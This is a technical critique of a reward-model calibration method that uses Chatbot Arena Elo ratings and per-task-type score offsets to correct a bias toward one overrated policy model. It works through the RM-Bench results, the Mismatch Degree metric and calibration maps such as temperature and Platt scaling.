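The history of the Gemma model suggests how the bias could arise. The training method in *SimPO* (2024) raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair above that of the rejected one by a set margin, averaging over tokens to limit the effect of length. Meng, Xia and Chen, in *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, report applying it to Gemma for about 100 minutes on eight GPUs, using preference data whose name combines UltraFeedback, a preference data set, and ArmoRM, a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers with those of a GPT-4 version, the length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. Scores barely changed on MMLU, a knowledge test (72.7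 to 72.2), and on school mathematics problems (87.4 to 88.0). Reward models trained on similar data may give high scores to the same features that made Gemma's answers more attractive to the judge, although Zhu and colleagues leave the exact cause open.

People also like the model. *SimPO* reports that the model ranked first on Chatbot Arena among those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with a rating of 1216 compared with 1201 for Claude 3 Sonnet. But AlpacaEval's GPT-4 opponent was rated 1250, which implies that the model should win only 45% of comparisons against it. People share the automatic judge's preference at least in part, but the judge overstated it.

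### From two ratings to 20,000 labels

The correction has six steps:

1. Sample 20,000 prompts from Preference700K, a collection that merges preference data from eight sources.
2. Generate one answer to each prompt with the overrated model and one with a reference model, which is GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments.
3. Score all the answers with the reward model that needs correcting.
4. Use the Elo formula to turn the two models' Arena ratings into a target win rate, P.
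5. Find the offset Δ for which the mean of σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) over all prompts equals P. Here s_O is the score of the overrated model's answer and s_R the score of the reference model's answer.
6. Add Δ to every score of the overrated model, label the answer that now scores higher as the preferred one, and fine-tune the reward model on these pairs for one pass.

The Mismatch Degree (MD) measures how far a reward model is from the target before or after the correction:

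MD = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

P̂ is the win rate that the reward model implies, calculated as the same mean of σ(score difference) but without the offset. The denominator is the largest possible error for a given target, so MD ranges from 0 to 1. Because MD uses an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the reward model overrates or underrates the policy model.

In the main experiment, the overrated Gemma model had an Arena rating of 1216 and GPT-4o-mini had 1273, which gives the Gemma model a target win rate of 0.42. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (Skywork) had an MD of 0.639 on this pair, so its implied win rate for the Gemma model was about 0.42 + 0.639 × 0.58 = 0.79.

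Suppose there were only five prompts, on which the Gemma model's answer led by 5, 4, 2, 1 and −0.5 points. These leads imply a win rate of 0.79. An offset of −2.9 lowers it to 0.42 and changes the leads to 2.1, 1.1, −0.9, −1.9 and −3.4, so the Gemma answer scores higher on two prompts instead of four. If all five leads had been equal and implied the same initial win rate, an offset of −1.65 would have been enough. Uneven leads require a larger offset because shifting a lead that is already large barely changes the win probability.

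No human looks at any of the 20,000 pairs, so nobody checks whether the reversed labels are right. The only human input to the labels is one number, the target win rate, and everything else comes from the reward model's ranking of the answers.

Fine-tuning then replaces the offset, which works only if the user knows which model wrote an answer. The fine-tuned reward model takes only text as input, so it has to learn which features of the text go with the reversed labels. The correction could affect RM-Bench scores only through these learned features. In the benchmark's Chat, Math and Code categories, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer to every prompt, so an offset tied to the author would change both scores equally.

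### Five reward models on RM-Bench

Any gain could come from the extra training, so Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned each reward model on the same pairs with its uncorrected labels. Each table cell gives the result for this control before the arrow and the result for the corrected model after it. All results are percentages except MD.

| Reward model | MD before correction | RM-Bench average | Chat | Hard | Easy |
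|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 70.0 → 71.5 | 68.9 → 73.9 | 47.6 → 49.3 | 88.5 → 89.4 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.6 → 68.5 | 63.1 → 64.5 | 45.8 → 45.4 | 85.4 → 87.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 65.2 → 65.2 | 61.4 → 63.2 | 40.0 → 36.3 | 86.7 → 89.5 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 68.4 → 69.0 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 49.8 → 48.3 | 82.9 → 84.9 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 65.8 → 66.0 | 58.5 → 60.2 | 35.3 → 34.8 | 91.3 → 92.1 |

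The control hardly differed from the original reward models, as expected when a model is trained on its own outputs. Correction raised the average by 0.74 points over the original models and by 0.64 over the control. Nearly all of the gain came from Chat, which rose in all five rows, by 2.5 points on average over the control. Code rose by 0.4 points on average, while Math and Safety each fell by about 0.2. On the Chat-Hard part of the older RewardBench, the change over the control ranged from −0.9 to +2.6 points.

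The Chat result is the most consistent but rests on the fewest prompts. With nine comparisons for each of the 129 prompts, Skywork's 5-point gain amounts to 58 of 1,161 comparisons. Comparisons that share a prompt tend to come out the same way, so six or seven prompts could account for the whole gain. The smaller gains of the other four reward models are each weak evidence, but all five models improved.

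The Hard and Easy columns count against the claim that correction makes reward models fairer. If correction reduced a bias towards showy presentation, accuracy should rise on Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the showier style. It fell below the control in four of the five reward models, by 3.7 points for Mistral. Accuracy on Easy comparisons, where the right answer is showier, rose in all five. Only Skywork improved on both measures, and the other four show the pattern expected of a scorer that gives more weight to length and Markdown. Zhu and colleagues emphasise the average and Chat scores, which don't show this shift.

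### Mismatch Degree as a predictor

Zhu and colleagues propose MD as a test of which reward models and policy models need correcting, and report a correlation of 0.747 between MD and the gain from correction. In one set of experiments, they kept Skywork and the reference model fixed and changed the policy model. The table shows the MD of each pair and the change in Skywork's RM-Bench results after correction.

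| Policy model paired with GPT-4o-mini | MD | Change in average | Change in Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO | 0.639 | +1.6 | +5.2 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 0.225 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.155 | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.088 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.048 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.032 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The correlation depends on which pairs and scores are included. It is 0.93 across the six averages here, or 0.81 without the first row. The method itself partly produces a positive correlation, because when MD is near zero, so is the offset. The "corrected" labels are then almost the same as the control labels, which had little effect on any reward model. The useful finding is that larger offsets raised RM-Bench scores rather than lowering them. MD is less informative for comparing reward models whose values are close. For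 example, Mistral (0.528) gained 0.5 points over its original version, while GRM (0.508) gained 1.1.

LLM judges have the bias too. Zhu and colleagues had several of them compare 1,000 pairs of answers from DeepSeek-V3 and the overrated Gemma model, in random order. The reported MD values imply that the Gemma model should win about 29% of the time. Skywork-Critic, a judge fine-tuned on preference pairs, preferred it in 66% of cases (MD 0.525), and Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to reason before judging, preferred it in 50% (MD 0.296). Two reasoning models came much closer but slightly underrated the Gemma model. Qwen3-8B preferred it in 23% of cases (MD 0.07) and DeepSeek-R1 in 21% (MD 0.104). Zhu and colleagues conclude that training judges to reason may reduce the bias. However, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same developer, so a preference for related models could have helped DeepSeek-R1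 look accurate.

### Real votes, and answers after training

Another way to match human preferences is to train on real Arena votes. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Skywork for one pass over a public set of about 55,000 Arena comparisons and compared the result with CHARM.

| Version of Skywork | MD | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.639 | 68.7 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 95.9 | 69.9 |
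| After CHARM | 0.03 | 73.9 | 62.4 | 53.9 | 95.8 | 71.5 |
| After training on Arena votes | 0.459 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 51.4 | 71.7 | 60.4 |

Training on the votes left most of the bias in place. Zhu and colleagues explain that public vote data contains too few comparisons with small research models such as this one. An Elo rating pools many more votes and uses results against shared opponents to link models that were never compared directly. This is a good reason to use ratings to estimate how one policy model compares with another.

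The 9.5-point drop in the RM-Bench average is harder to interpret. RM-Bench marks factual errors and failed code as wrong, and in Safety it rewards refusing harmful requests. Arena voters choose whichever answer they like, and someone who asks for something harmful may well prefer the answer that provides it. Single votes are also noisy training labels. But if training on human choices can lower RM-Bench scores this much, a higher RM-Bench score isn't evidence that a reward model agrees more with people.

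A more direct check would use votes that played no part in the correction. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides for this purpose 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, covering 20 LLMs. In the CHARM experiments, Zhu and colleagues compared implied win rates with Elo win rates for 24 policy models on AlpacaEval and found that the two matched more closely after correction, but they did not test the correction on separate votes.

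Some of that improvement is automatic, since lowering the reward model's scores for the Gemma model moves every opponent's win rate against it in the right direction. The results for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large are more informative because their win rates also moved closer to the Elo values, even though neither model was used in the correction. This supports the idea that the reward model learns something about text from fine-tuning that applies beyond one policy model.

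The 2026 paper also uses IFEval to test instruction following after preference training. A program can check whether an answer meets this benchmark's demands, such as a minimum number of words. IFEval is a reasonable way to test whether a corrected reward model makes a policy model better or worse at following explicit instructions, but it doesn't measure whether people prefer the resulting answers.

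### Whether Arena ratings give the right target

CHARM compares two win rates averaged over different prompts. The Elo win rate comes from prompts that Arena users wrote, while the reward model's implied win rate comes from the sample of Preference700K. If a policy model is better at some tasks than others, the two win rates can differ even when the reward model is perfect.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of writing comparisons and 30% of code comparisons. On a site where 40% of prompts are writing and 60% are code, A wins 42% overall. In a sample with 80% writing, it wins 54%. A perfect reward model would have an MD of 0.12 / 0.58, or about 0.21, and CHARM would adjust its scores even though they were accurate. That MD is close to Gemma-2-27b-it's 0.225 and larger than BTRM's 0.162. A difference in prompt mix is unlikely to explain Skywork's 0.639, since the Gemma model would actually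 have to win 79% of comparisons in the sample.

Zhu and colleagues defend using Arena ratings by noting that AlpacaEval's ranking of models has a 98% rank correlation with Arena's. This shows that two very different sets of prompts can produce nearly the same ranking. But the correlation can be high over many models even when the errors on a few are large, as they are for the Gemma model. Zhu and colleagues also fit the offset on a different set of prompts from AlpacaEval's.

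The ratings also reflect presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ratings. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most frontier models of the time. GPT-4o-mini is CHARM's reference model, so part of its lead over the Gemma model may be due to presentation. If GPT-4o-mini's rating alone were 40 points lower, the target would be 0.48 instead of 0.42. The controls would probably change the Gemma model's rating too, so the target could rise or fall.

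Controlled ratings are the better target if the reward model is meant to identify the more accurate answer, but uncontrolled ratings are the right target if it is meant to predict votes, because a preference for clear formatting is a real preference.

### Emoji and bold text

After correction, the reward model had a weaker preference for emoji and bold text. Zhu and colleagues treat this as the removal of a bias, and part of the preference was probably unwarranted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues) describes preference models as relying too heavily on length, structure and style, at the expense of substance.

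But voters also reward presentation. Li and colleagues found that length had the largest effect on Arena votes and Markdown elements a smaller one. A later analysis by Arena also included emoji count and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except "negative". Controlling for these features lowered the ranks of expressive models such as Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7's. Both analyses are observational, so a longer answer may win because it includes useful reasoning, and a cheerful one may come from a better model.

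A reward model that matched Arena perfectly would therefore keep some preference for expressive answers, but a target win rate for two policy models can't determine how much. Suppose each additional emoji adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning a human vote but 0.5 to the log-odds implied by the reward model. Removing the whole preference would overcorrect, because only 0.3 of it is excess. Fitting the style-controlled regression to both the human votes and the reward model's choices on the same pairs would show the excess for each feature.

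The Hard and Easy results suggest that the correction can also strengthen some style preferences, possibly because the reversed labels all favour GPT-4o-mini, whose answers may be long and heavily formatted. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to score the Gemma model's emoji lower and GPT-4o-mini's headings higher. Repeating the correction with a reference model that writes plainly would test this.

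### One constant for every answer

Using one offset also assumes that every answer is overrated by the same amount. If the cause is a feature such as emoji, the offset wrongly penalises the model's answers without that feature, as in the earlier example of a bonus for bullet points.

Exactly one offset always matches the target, whether or not the assumption is true, because the implied win rate rises steadily from 0 to 1 as Δ goes from very negative to very positive values. Matching the target is therefore not evidence for the assumption.

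Correcting several policy models at once is a slightly stronger test of whether constant offsets are adequate. Zhu and colleagues fitted offsets jointly for four models so that the scores would match the full table of Elo win rates. An exact match is no longer guaranteed, because four models have six distinct win rates but only three free offsets (adding the same constant to all four changes nothing). The resulting reward model scored 71.6 on RM-Bench, against 71.5 for the one corrected for a single policy model. The procedure therefore still works with several models, but a better measure of whether constants are adequate would be how closely the offsets reproduced all six win rates.

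This assumption matters most when the reward model's error differs between task types. For example, a reward model might overrate one of two policy models by 2 points on creative writing and not at all on mathematics, although people like both models' answers equally. With equal numbers of prompts from each task type, the fitted offset is −1, the implied win rate is 0.50 overall, and MD is zero. But the corrected reward model still gives the overrated model a 73% chance of winning on every writing prompt, and it now gives that model a 27% chance on every mathematics prompt, where the scores were right before the correction.

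## A separate offset for each task type

Fitting an offset within each task type avoids this error, because writing would then get an offset of −2 and mathematics none. Zhu and colleagues tried this in one experiment, with the same overrated Gemma model, reference model (GPT-4o-mini) and reward model (Skywork) as in their main test. Skywork's RM-Bench average rose by 0.9 points more than with a single offset. They still kept the single offset as their main method because it is simpler and doesn't require sorting prompts by task type.

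### Six task types

The procedure adds a sorting step to the basic method:

1. GPT-5 sorts the prompts in the calibration data into six types: mathematics and reasoning, creative writing, code generation, factual questions, instruction following, and others.
2. Within each type, the researchers compute the Mismatch Degree (MD) and fit an offset for the Gemma model's scores.
3. They relabel each type's pairs using that type's offset.
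4. They merge the six relabelled sets and fine-tune one reward model on all of them.

The researchers use the category labels only to prepare the training data, so nobody has to classify a new prompt when the finished reward model scores an answer. But from the relabelled pairs, Skywork has to learn to deduct a lot for a certain style in an answer to a factual question and only a little for the same style in a worked equation. Zhu and colleagues don't report the MD of each type after training, so it isn't clear how well Skywork learned this.

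| Task type | MD | Implied win rate of the Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.894 | 0.94 |
| Others | 0.875 | 0.93 |
| Code generation | 0.736 | 0.85 |
| Creative writing | 0.538 | 0.74 |
| Instruction following | 0.411 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 0.322 | 0.62 |

The last column follows from the MDs if every type has a target win rate of 0.446. The main experiment used a target of 0.42, but the single-offset scores that Zhu and colleagues list here for comparison are identical to the scores from a rerun with newer Arena ratings. Those ratings, 1278 for the Gemma model and 1316 for GPT-4o-mini, give a target of 0.446.

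MD has no sign, so the column also depends on the assumption that Skywork overrates the Gemma model in every type. This is certain for factual questions and "others", because with a target of 0.446, even a reward model that always preferred GPT-4o-mini would have an MD of only 0.80. It is likely for the remaining types, because the implied win rate over all prompts was 0.79.

Zhu and colleagues don't explain the order of the types. Creative writing has only the fourth-largest error, even though taste matters most there. Perhaps both models usually answer factual questions correctly, so style decides the score, while in mathematics a wrong result limits how much style can raise the score. Code doesn't fit this explanation well, since its answers can also be plainly wrong, yet its MD is more than twice that of mathematics.

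### One offset or two

To see what a single offset does when the errors differ this much, suppose there are equal numbers of factual questions and mathematics prompts, and the Gemma model's lead over GPT-4o-mini is the same on every prompt within a type. A lead of 2.77 points gives the win rate of 0.94 for factual questions, and a lead of 0.51 gives the 0.62 for mathematics. The target win rate, about 0.45, corresponds to trailing by 0.22 points.

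Separate offsets need only a subtraction:

factual questions: −0.22 − 2.77 = −2.99

mathematics: −0.22 − 0.51 = −0.73

A shared offset Δ has to bring the average of the two win rates to the target:

½ × [σ(2.77 + Δ) + σ(0.51 + Δ)] = 0.446

The shared offset comes out at about −1.93. With it, the Gemma model still leads by 0.84 on factual questions, a win rate of 0.70, but now trails by 1.42 in mathematics, a win rate of 0.19. The average win rate is on target, but each task type misses the target by about 25 points. Mathematics was only 18 points too high before the correction, so the shared offset has moved it further from the target.

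With constant leads, every pair in a type gets the same label. A second example with three prompts per type gives a better idea of the training data. The last three columns show how many pairs have the Gemma model's answer labeled "preferred".

| Task type | Gemma model's leads | No offset | Shared offset (−2.1) | Separate offsets (−3.3 and −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 4.5, 3, 1.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
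| Mathematics | 2, 0.5, −1 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Both methods reverse three labels. The shared offset reverses two in mathematics and one in factual questions, while the separate offsets reverse one in mathematics and two in factual questions. Separate offsets therefore move corrections to the task types where the reward model overrates the Gemma model most, without necessarily making more corrections.

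### Gains on RM-Bench

| Version of Skywork | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.7 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 95.9 | 69.9 |
| One offset for all prompts | 72.5 | 62.9 | 54.4 | 95.7 | 71.4 |
| Six offsets | 74.2 | 64.2 | 54.5 | 96.2 | 72.3 |
| Gain of six offsets over one | +1.7 | +1.3 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.9 |

The average counts the four categories equally, so Chat has a quarter of the weight but only about a tenth of the prompts. If every prompt counted equally, the gain would still be about 0.9 points.

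Each gain is small when counted in prompts. The 1.7 points in Chat are equivalent to getting all nine comparisons right on about two more of the 129 prompts. The 1.3 points in Math are equivalent to about seven of 529 prompts, so that result is a little more reliable. The 0.1 points in Code are two comparisons out of 2,052.

The Code result makes sense because a single offset already corrects code, even though code seemed to need a lot of correction, with an MD of 0.736. The category-wise method's benefit for a task type depends on how far that type's own offset is from the shared one, and code's is probably close. Repeating the constant-lead calculation for all six types, with equal numbers of prompts, gives a shared offset of −1.82.

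| Task type | Its own offset | Win rate after the shared offset of −1.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | −2.99 | 0.72 |
| Others | −2.82 | 0.69 |
| Code generation | −1.98 | 0.49 |
| Creative writing | −1.28 | 0.32 |
| Instruction following | −0.94 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | −0.73 | 0.21 |

After the shared offset, code is 4 points from the target and mathematics is 23. A separate offset would change few labels in code and many in mathematics, which fits the gains of 0.1 and 1.3. The calculation is rough because the real leads vary from prompt to prompt and the real task types differ in size. It also doesn't explain why the shared offset improved Math by 0.9 points when it should have pushed mathematics too far. RM-Bench measures whether a scorer prefers the correct answer, and a reward model can improve at this while its win rate for one policy model moves away from the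 human win rate.

RM-Bench mostly lacks the task types with the largest changes. It has no column for factual questions, which have the highest MD, or for creative writing or instruction following. Chat comes closest to testing factual accuracy because it contains planted factual errors, but its prompts are general requests rather than factual questions. A test on RewardBench 2 would cover factual accuracy and instruction following. Zhu and colleagues report no IFEval result for the category-wise version.

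Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of prompts in each type either. The unweighted average of the six MDs is 0.63, close to the 0.64 reported for all prompts together, but many different mixes of types would give the same figure. The offsets are probably precise enough, since even a type with only 1,000 of the 20,000 prompts would have a standard error of at most 1.6 points in its implied win rate. The sizes matter more for understanding the result, because if "others" held a third of the prompts, much of the gain might come from correcting a type that nobody has described. Some prompts also belong to two types, such as a request for a poem of exactly fifty words, and they report no check of how GPT-5 sorted these prompts.

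### Newer ratings and other reference models

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown, though the rerun with newer ratings gives some idea of it. Zhu and colleagues reran the single-offset correction because Arena's ratings change as votes arrive and new models join, and they wanted to know whether CHARM would need refitting each time.

| Ratings used | Gemma model | GPT-4o-mini | Target | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
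|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1216 | 1273 | 0.42 | 73.9 | 62.4 | 53.9 | 95.8 | 71.5 |
| Newer | 1278 | 1316 | 0.45 | 72.5 | 62.9 | 54.4 | 95.7 | 71.4 |

Both ratings rose, by 62 and 43 points, but CHARM uses only the gap between them, which shrank from 57 points to 38. The average hardly changed, which supports the claim that the method doesn't need frequent refitting. Chat, however, fell by 1.4 points when the target moved by less than 3. That is nearly as much as the 1.7 points that the six offsets added. The higher target needs a smaller offset, which may have caused part of the drop, and the rest may be chance.

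Compared with the older run, the six offsets add 0.3 points in Chat, 1.8 in Math, 0.6 in Code and 0.4 in Safety. The average gain is then 0.8 instead of 0.9, so the overall result holds, but most of the Chat gain disappears and Math becomes the category with the clearest benefit.

Even that benefit isn't unique to separate offsets, since changing the reference model can improve Math as much. In another set of experiments, Zhu and colleagues kept the Gemma model as the overrated one and replaced GPT-4o-mini with other reference models, using a single offset each time. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the reference, Skywork scored 64.7 in Math and 55.0 in Code, compared with 64.2 and 54.5 for the category-wise version. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 64.5 in Math.

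The category-wise version still has the highest average of the paper's corrected versions of Skywork. The next best, which uses the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the reference, averages 71.8. A 0.5-point lead over the best of about a dozen single-offset runs is some evidence, though not strong, that separate offsets help. It can't show which of the six offsets mattered.

Two more experiments would help. Training each version several times with different random seeds would measure the noise. Giving each type another type's offset, for instance −0.73 to factual questions and −2.99 to mathematics, would test whether the gain depends on matching offsets to types. If the gain remained, it would probably come from the greater variety of labels rather than a better correction.

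### One target for all six types

A more basic problem concerns the win rate that the offsets are meant to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues compute it from a single Arena rating for each policy model, and nothing in their account of the category-wise experiment mentions ratings by category. The method then seems to push all six types towards the same human win rate. The argument against this has three premises:

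1. Within a task type, a reward model's implied win rate should match the share of comparisons of that type in which people prefer the Gemma model.
2. This share differs between task types.
3. The category-wise method uses the same target for every type.

It follows that the corrected win rate will be wrong in any type where people's preferences differ from the overall rating.

The earlier example of prompt mix shows how serious this could be. People prefer model A in 60% of writing comparisons, 30% of code comparisons and 42% overall. A reward model that reproduces both category rates exactly has no overall MD, so a single offset correctly leaves its scores alone. With a shared target of 42%, the same reward model has an MD of 0.31 in writing and 0.21 in code. The category-wise method would lower A's writing scores by about 0.73 points and raise its code scores by about 0.52, until A won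 42% of each, which would make its correct win rates wrong in both categories. The MD of 0.31 is close to the 0.322 that Zhu and colleagues report for mathematics, so an MD of that size could come entirely from a difference in human preferences.

The first premise is CHARM's own assumption, applied within a single task type. Someone who wants a reward model to recognise correct answers may reject this premise, particularly for factual questions, where voters can miss an error. But that would be a reason to reject CHARM's use of Arena ratings whether or not it uses separate offsets.

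The second premise depends on how people compare these particular models. GPT-4o-mini's overall rating depends partly on what Arena users ask and how the model formats its replies. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article written after the model's surprisingly high debut, examined votes from its matchups, especially those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and that Claude sometimes lost because it refused a request. Neither advantage is likely to matter equally for a proof, a short story and a question about a date.

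Arena's category ratings give a direct measure. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) listed more than ten categories, including coding and mathematics, and coding had 280,000 of the 1.5 million votes. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) gives ratings for hard prompts in October 2025, and lmlearning.cn's *LMArena Coding Arena 代码能力排行榜* reproduces the coding ratings of May 2026.

| Ratings | Gemma model | GPT-4o-mini | Gap | Gemma model's win rate |
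|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (newer ratings in CHARM) | 1278 | 1316 | 38 | 0.45 |
| Hard prompts | 1267 ± 11 | 1306 ± 5 | 39 | 0.44 |
| Coding | 1272 ± 15 | 1349 ± 7 | 77 | 0.39 |

On hard prompts, people's preferences match the shared target of 0.446 almost exactly. In coding, the rating gap is twice the overall gap. If the two margins of error are independent, the coding win rate lies between about 0.37 and 0.41, which excludes the shared target. The ratings come from different dates, and the overall gap changed by 19 points between the two versions that Zhu and colleagues used, but that change is only half of the difference between the coding gap and the overall gap.

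For creative writing, the shift may go the other way. Arena (2026) rates the Gemma model at 1285 in that category as of March 2026. Its base model, Gemma-2-9b-it, appears to be the entry rated about 1259, judging by the developer, licence and vote count. The extra training with preference pairs therefore raised the rating by about 26 points in creative writing, compared with 16 on hard prompts and 1 in coding. This is weak evidence because the margins of error on these gains are wide (about 17 points for creative writing and for coding), but it is consistent with the training mostly improving style. If so, the shared target would be too high for code and too low for creative writing.

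### How much the shared target costs

One argument for the shared target is that the reward model's errors are much larger than the differences in human preference. Skywork's implied win rates for the Gemma model range from 0.62 to 0.94 across the six task types, while the human rates for hard prompts and coding differ by only 5 points. Most of the variation in MD must come from the reward model, unless human preferences vary far more in the task types without human ratings.

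In coding, Skywork's implied win rate was 0.85, 46 points above the human rate of about 0.39. An offset fitted to the shared target removes 41 points of that error. Using the coding ratings instead would change the MD from 0.736 to 0.76 and, with constant leads, the offset from −1.98 to −2.21. The correction would be slightly better.

Moving a win rate to the shared target of 0.446 is worse than leaving it uncorrected if the human win rate is closer to the reward model's original figure than to 0.446. For creative writing, where the original figure is 0.74, people would have to prefer the Gemma model in more than about 59% of comparisons. For mathematics the threshold is only 53%, but the Gemma model would need a mathematics rating at least 24 points above GPT-4o-mini's, which is implausible for a 9-billion-parameter model that trails GPT-4o-mini by 77 points in coding.

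Mathematics is the harder case when separate offsets are compared with a single offset instead of with no correction. In the calculation for six types, the single offset lowered the Gemma model's win rate in mathematics to 0.21. If people prefer the Gemma model in fewer than a third of mathematics comparisons (a gap of more than about 120 points), then 0.21 is closer to the truth than 0.446, though only by accident. The coding gap of 77 points makes this unlikely but not impossible. Zhu and colleagues also found their clearest gain in mathematics, so a category rating would be most useful there.

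The RM-Bench results show that the category-wise method helped Skywork identify correct answers, but they don't settle the question, because those answers would be correct whatever the human win rate was. A direct test would be to refit the offsets with Arena's ratings for coding, mathematics and creative writing, keep the overall ratings for the other types, and compare the original and refitted offsets with held-out human votes in each category.

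Such a test needs no new human labels for those three types, but it has less data. The Gemma model has 1,471 votes in coding and 1,671 in creative writing. That is enough for this pair of models, since the coding target is uncertain by about 2 points either way, while the error it corrects is 46 points. Having less data would be a bigger problem for a policy model that Skywork overrates only slightly, or for one with a few hundred votes in a category.

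Category ratings would also remove the problem of prompt mix, as long as Arena and GPT-5 sort prompts the same way. But Arena's coding category and GPT-5's "code generation" may not cover the same prompts, and a request to explain code could be sorted either way. Arena also appears to have no category for factual questions, where the measured MD is largest. The target for that type would have to come from the overall rating or from new votes.

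## Fitting a probability map for each task type

Fitting a probability map requires individual human judgements, whereas a score offset requires only the rate at which people prefer one policy model to another. An analyst collects human labels for a calibration set of cases that the judge has already scored. The analyst then fits a function from the judge's score to either how often people share the judge's preference or how often the answers are correct, as observed in the calibration set. The analyst repeats this for code, mathematics and creative writing, so each task type has its own function.

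Maps and offsets correct different errors. In the earlier calculation, an offset of −1.28 lowered the Gemma model's win rate in creative writing from 0.74 to the target of 0.446. A map that only shrinks score gaps can lower 0.74 towards 0.50 but never below it, because its only input is the size of the gap, not which model wrote the answer. An offset can't correct a judge whose preferences are too strong between every pair of policy models.

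### Three common maps

Temperature scaling, the stretch described earlier, divides the judge's log-odds, written logit(p), by a constant T:

p′ = σ(logit(p) / T)

For a reward model, logit(p) is the score gap r₁ − r₂. The analyst picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. A T above 1 corrects overconfidence and a T below 1 corrects underconfidence, but no T can move a probability across 0.5.

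Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, adds a shift:

p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

The shift b matters when a judge rates single answers too generously. The constant that corrected the earlier ten-case judge is a Platt map with a = 1 and b = −0.81. The best temperature for that judge, about 1.8, gives the two groups 0.77 and 0.56 instead of the correct 0.8 and 0.4. In comparisons of two answers, b shifts the probability of the first answer, so it corrects position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. If every pair enters the calibration set in both orders, the fitted b is zero and Platt scaling reduces to temperature scaling.

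Both maps assume that the true log-odds are a linear function of the judge's log-odds. No straight line would fit if, for example, people agreed with a judge 55% of the time whether it gave a probability of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and 95% of the time when it gave 0.9.

Isotonic regression drops the straight line and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower rate. The procedure has three steps:

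1. Sort the labelled cases by score and treat each one as a block whose value is its outcome, 1 or 0.
2. Wherever a block has a lower value than the block before it, merge the two and give the merged block their average outcome.
3. Repeat until the values never fall.

For example, six answers might have scores of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means correct. Isotonic regression averages the second and third outcomes to 0.5, then adds the fourth, which lowers the average to 0.33. The final probabilities are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 1. The method can fit a plateau or a sudden jump, but here it assigns a probability of 1 to every answer scoring 0.90 or higher, based on only two cases. It also gives the same probability to answers that the judge scored differently.

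Each of the three maps depends only on the score, so it gives the same probability to any two cases with the same score, even if one is a working program and the other a sonnet. The simplest way around this limit is to fit a separate map for each task type.

### One temperature for code and writing

Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers and assigns either 75% or 90% confidence to the one it prefers. The calibration set has 100 comparisons at each confidence level for code and 100 at each level for writing.

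| Judge's confidence | People agree, code | People agree, writing | Code's own map (T = 0.80) | Writing's own map (T = 2.0) | Shared map (T = 1.27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 63% | 80% | 63% | 70% |
| 90% | 94% | 75% | 94% | 75% | 85% |

The judge is slightly underconfident on code and very overconfident on writing. Separate temperatures correct both almost exactly. A shared temperature looks nearly as good on the pooled data, where it predicts 70% and 85% agreement and people agree 71.5% and 84.5% of the time. Within each category, though, its predictions are off by about 9 points on average, too low on code and too high on writing. Compared with the uncorrected judge, it reduces the error on writing from 13.5 points but doubles the error on code from 4.5.

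Fitting a separate map for each task type changes the judge's stated confidence but not its picks. This helps when, for instance, a team sends every comparison below 70% to a human. The shared map would give 70% to writing comparisons that should get 63%.

The fit is this close partly because the example has only two confidence levels. Each observed percentage comes from 100 comparisons, so it has a standard error of 2 to 5 points. A separate map therefore reproduces some chance variation along with the real difference between categories.

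### Regression on features of the answers

A judge's error may depend on more than its score and the task type. Bridge, a statistical model by Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, adds measurable features of the answers to the regression. It assumes that people's ratings reflect a hidden score h, and that the judge's own hidden score z is a distorted copy of it:

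z = β·h + γ·x

Here x is a list of features, such as length, and γ holds one coefficient for each feature. Solving for h gives the human probability. With only two possible verdicts, it is

p(people prefer the second answer) = σ((z − γ·x) / β − α)

where α is a cut-off. If γ is zero, this is Platt scaling with a = 1/β and b = −α. For ratings with more than two levels, or comparisons with ties, the model has one cut-off between each pair of neighbouring verdicts.

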